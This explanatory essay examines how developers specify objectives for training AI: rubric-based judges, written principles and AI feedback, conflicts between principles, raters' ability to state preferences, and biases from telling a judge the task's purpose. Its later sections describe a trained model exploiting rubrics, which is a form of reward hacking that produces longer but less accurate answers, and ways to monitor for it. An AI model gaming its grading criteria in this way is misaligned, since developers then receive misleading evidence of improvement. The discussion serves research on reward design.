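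Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In a third of cases, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Splitting criteria into smaller ones could help with the first kind of mistake, but *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that developers can take this too far and recommends "the smallest meaningful unit". For example, separate criteria for mentioning ibuprofen and mentioning blood pressure would give full marks to an answer that wrongly said ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure.

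### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can write general principles once instead of a rubric for every request. In the basic form of AI feedback, a model reads a request, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices then train a reward model, as human raters' choices would. The method is cheap, and developers who change their minds can edit the principles and generate new labels without retraining raters.

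Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation of how an earlier version of this process used the principles in its constitution. The model applied one principle each time it compared two answers, so each principle came up many times during training, but the model never had to apply them all at once.

When principles conflict, the label therefore depends on which one the model draws. Suppose one principle favours answer A because it reassures the user, and another favours B because it is safer. If the model draws each principle equally often, each answer is preferred in half the labels. If the developers then add a second principle about safety, B is preferred in two-thirds, although nobody decided that safety should count twice as much as reassurance. Anthropic's latest system cards don't name a training method, so outsiders can't tell how the company settles such conflicts now.

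A model can also read the whole document at once. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested whether this produces consistent verdicts. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asked for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing would "definitely" halve IT costs. The researchers collected five OpenAI models' answers to samples of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read OpenAI's complete Model Spec and judged whether the answers complied.

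Any two of these judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the Spec's principles and wording. Among the requests where the OpenAI models' answers varied most, all five answers were problematic by majority vote for 9.7 per cent. If one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4 per cent.

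The requests were deliberately difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones. The test used a 2025 version of the Spec, and OpenAI may have resolved some of the conflicts in later revisions. But that version was already long and detailed, and three capable models still drew different conclusions from it.

### How often do principles settle the matter?

Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to interpret principles *discretion*, a term they borrow from law. A judge in court has discretion when the rules point in different directions or don't cover the case. In the same way, a list of principles can stand in three relations to a pair of answers:

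- *consensus*, when at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other;
- *conflict*, when two principles favour different answers;
- *indifference*, when no principle favours either.

The researchers tested how common these are using 21 principles from an earlier project that had gathered the public's views on how AI should behave. The principles included "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" and "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery, or cruelty." GPT-4o applied each principle separately to pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. At that rate, they would conflict on 6,600 to 8,800 of Anthropic's 44,000 training comparisons on harmlessness. Pairs where no principle favoured either answer would also be left unresolved.

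Developers can't easily fix this by rewriting the principles. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts, while narrowing each principle reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

The researchers then measured how often each judge, human or model, went against a consensus of the principles. They also used conflicts between principles to work out which ones each judge put first. They fitted a weight for each principle with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating each conflict as a match between two principles that the judge decides. The last two columns of the table compare the resulting rankings with the human raters' ranking. A figure of 0 means the same order, 100 means the reverse order, and about 50 is what two unrelated orders would give.

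| Judge | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking gap, Anthropic | Ranking gap, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3 reward model trained on their choices | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35% | 25% |

GPT-4o's near-perfect agreement with the consensus means little, because the consensus itself came from GPT-4o's judgments. Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in describing the human raters' departures from it as arbitrary. The raters had never seen these 21 principles, and Anthropic's workers had mostly followed their own ideas of harm. A rater who went against the list may have been applying a sensible standard that wasn't on it.

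The differences in ranking are more informative, since they show how principles are weighed when the written text doesn't settle the answer. In Anthropic's data, human raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The three commercial models mostly put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. No principle won every conflict for the human raters, so a developer couldn't reproduce their judgements by putting the principles in a strict order of priority. The models are now old, and newer ones may rank the principles differently.

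Written principles therefore remove some ambiguity, because a judge who follows them has no choice to make when they all agree. When they don't, whoever applies them has to decide. A developer who replaces human raters with a model also replaces the raters' priorities with the model's, even if the principles stay the same. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) builds on these results and adds that judges can misread or ignore even a clear principle, so the principles a company publishes may differ from those its training enforces.

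The data on separate questions are less conclusive. When PKU's raters judged helpfulness alone, their ranking of the principles differed from the one behind their overall verdicts by 26 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when they judged safety alone. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall verdicts favoured helpfulness, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between the two figures could be chance. Both figures are clearly above zero, though, so asking separate questions revealed a trade-off that the overall question hid.

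### Can people say what they want?

All these remedies assume that someone can put the objective into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this assumption using choices between lotteries, where people had only their own wishes to interpret.

Their analysis covers 267 people in the United States. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them, and they could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. For each person, the researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, then compared how well each predicted the new choices. People had a reason to write carefully because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

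| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

A gap of 3 points is less than half a question out of 13. But compared with having no information, the instructions added 6 points and the choices added 9. Two well-chosen questions were enough to match the written instructions. Results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4.

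The third row of the table suggests that people's preferences could be put into words, but that people had trouble doing it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters and often used words such as "highest" and "chance". The AI-written instructions averaged 1,546 characters and more often mentioned expected value, the average amount a lottery pays. Length may explain part of the difference, and people may have written less because the software let them move on after a minute.

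Instructions worked worst for people whose choices didn't follow a simple rule. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard economic theory their preference shouldn't change. Each additional reversal of this general kind reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

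People were also poor judges of their own instructions. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, only 56 per cent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Developers may be equally poor judges of whether their guidelines express what the company wants.

The comparison does favour choices, because success is measured by how well each method predicts further choices. Someone who reverses their preference between the two lottery pairs may regard this as a mistake, and their instructions may describe how they would rather choose. Developers also have months to revise a document and colleagues to criticise it. Developers would probably do best to use both methods. They could judge a few dozen pairs of answers themselves, have a model draft a guideline from those judgements, and correct the draft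 wherever it describes something they did but don't endorse.

### Telling raters the criterion or the purpose

Stating the objective clearly can mean two things. Developers can tell a rater the *criterion*, such as "Choose the answer that better helps this user make a safe decision," or the *purpose* of the labels, such as "Your choices will train our model to stop giving careless medical advice." A rater needs the criterion to know what question to answer. Stating the purpose reveals what the developers hope to find, and a helpful rater may start to supply it.

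People respond to the purpose of a task, as they did when they gave up money in bargaining games because they thought they were training an AI. Models can respond too. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls with investors and score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In one version of the prompt, they added a sentence saying that the score would later help to predict the company's stock returns, and kept everything else the same.

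The researchers tested the scores by calculating the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so they looked separately at the months before and after.

| Prompt | Monthly return before the cutoff | Monthly return after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not mentioned | 1.07% | 2.24% |
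| Purpose mentioned | 1.55% | 2.27% |

The advantage vanished after the cutoff, though it should have continued if knowing the purpose had helped the model read the transcripts better. Cao and colleagues conclude that the added sentence led the model to shift its scores towards patterns in its training data that were related to later returns. The scores looked more useful but measured the transcripts' content less accurately. In another test, which used the scores to forecast returns month by month, those from the prompt that mentioned the purpose led before the cutoff but fell behind after it.

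The experiment used one small model on a financial task, and human raters haven't memorized next month's stock prices. Its warning applies more directly to AI feedback. If a developer tells an AI judge that its ratings will show whether a new model is safer than the old one, that information may bias the judge toward rating the new model as safer.

Even so, developers have reasons to tell human raters something about the purpose. Raters need to know who will read the answers, because a good reply to a nurse may be a bad one for a patient. They may also not want to contribute to some products. Raters with authority in Coyne's sense, who help to decide how a system behaves, can't do so without knowing what they are deciding. The criterion itself can also reveal the purpose, since a guideline full of warnings about overcautious refusals shows what the developers want to change. Developers could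 still give raters the full criterion, describe the users and say that the labels will train a model, without saying which results they hope for.

### When a precise criterion is wrong

A clearly stated objective can still be the wrong one. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on a literal reading of the request may reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, even if the rest of the conversation shows that the user is well past beginner level. A thoughtful rater given a vague question could have noticed the user's level. With the literal rubric, every judge makes the same mistake, and training teaches the model to make it too.

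The ibuprofen rubric has a worse gap. Suppose answer C explains the interaction, asks about the tablets, suggests a pharmacist and is friendly, but also tells the user to stop her blood-pressure medicine while her headache lasts. It meets all four criteria and earns a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.89 for answer B, because the rubric's author didn't think to include a rule against dangerous additions.

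Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this problem even with their stronger judge. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges comparing answers without rubrics preferred those it gave before training. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness and on criteria that reward an answer for including something. It had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers suggest that criteria rewarding inclusion encourage longer answers with more claims, although their evidence is only a correlation.

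Adding the missing rules does not always help. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for common errors, but their trained models scored 37.2 per cent on HealthBench with or without them. The researchers suggest that models are bad at writing such criteria because it takes experience to predict how an answer will go wrong. Physicians might write better ones.

Rubric authors can also write better criteria in the first place. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* has them read several answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before they write any criteria. This should help with the Spanish learner, whose real need a careful reader can find in the conversation. It wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to foresee answer C.

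Other proposals change how scores on the criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, an answer can offset missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. An answer that left out the drug interaction but met the other three criteria would still score 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion in a group. This prevents such offsetting within a group, but it doesn't help when a requirement is missing from the list.

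Developers can also monitor training for signs that the model is exploiting the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different family of models marks the answers again every 20 training steps, and a growing gap between the two sets of marks is a warning. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests whether the judge still gives credit for a criterion after the relevant evidence is removed from the answer. Both checks can expose a lenient judge, but neither would catch answer C, because it meets the criteria as written.

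The best defence of precise criteria is that people can inspect and correct them. Someone who has seen answer C can add a line about stopping medicines. If raters had approved answer C when told to choose the "better" answer, the developers would have had no particular line to fix. Mahmoud and colleagues cite other researchers who argue for revising rubrics during training, because new faults appear as the model changes.

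But somebody has to notice answer C first, and a judge who looks only at the rubric won't. Developers who train on precise criteria therefore still need some judges to compare whole answers without a rubric. Those judges have their own biases, including a familiar preference for longer answers. In Mahmoud's experiment, that bias should have helped the wordier trained model, which makes the judges' preference for the original harder to dismiss.
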